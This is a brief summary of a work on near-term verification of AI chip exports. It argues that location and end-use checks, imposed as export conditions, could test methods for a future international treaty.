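*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* argues that checks on where exported chips are and who uses them could test methods for a later treaty. Under export controls, a country can make these checks a condition of sale, so they could begin before the major powers reach any agreement.
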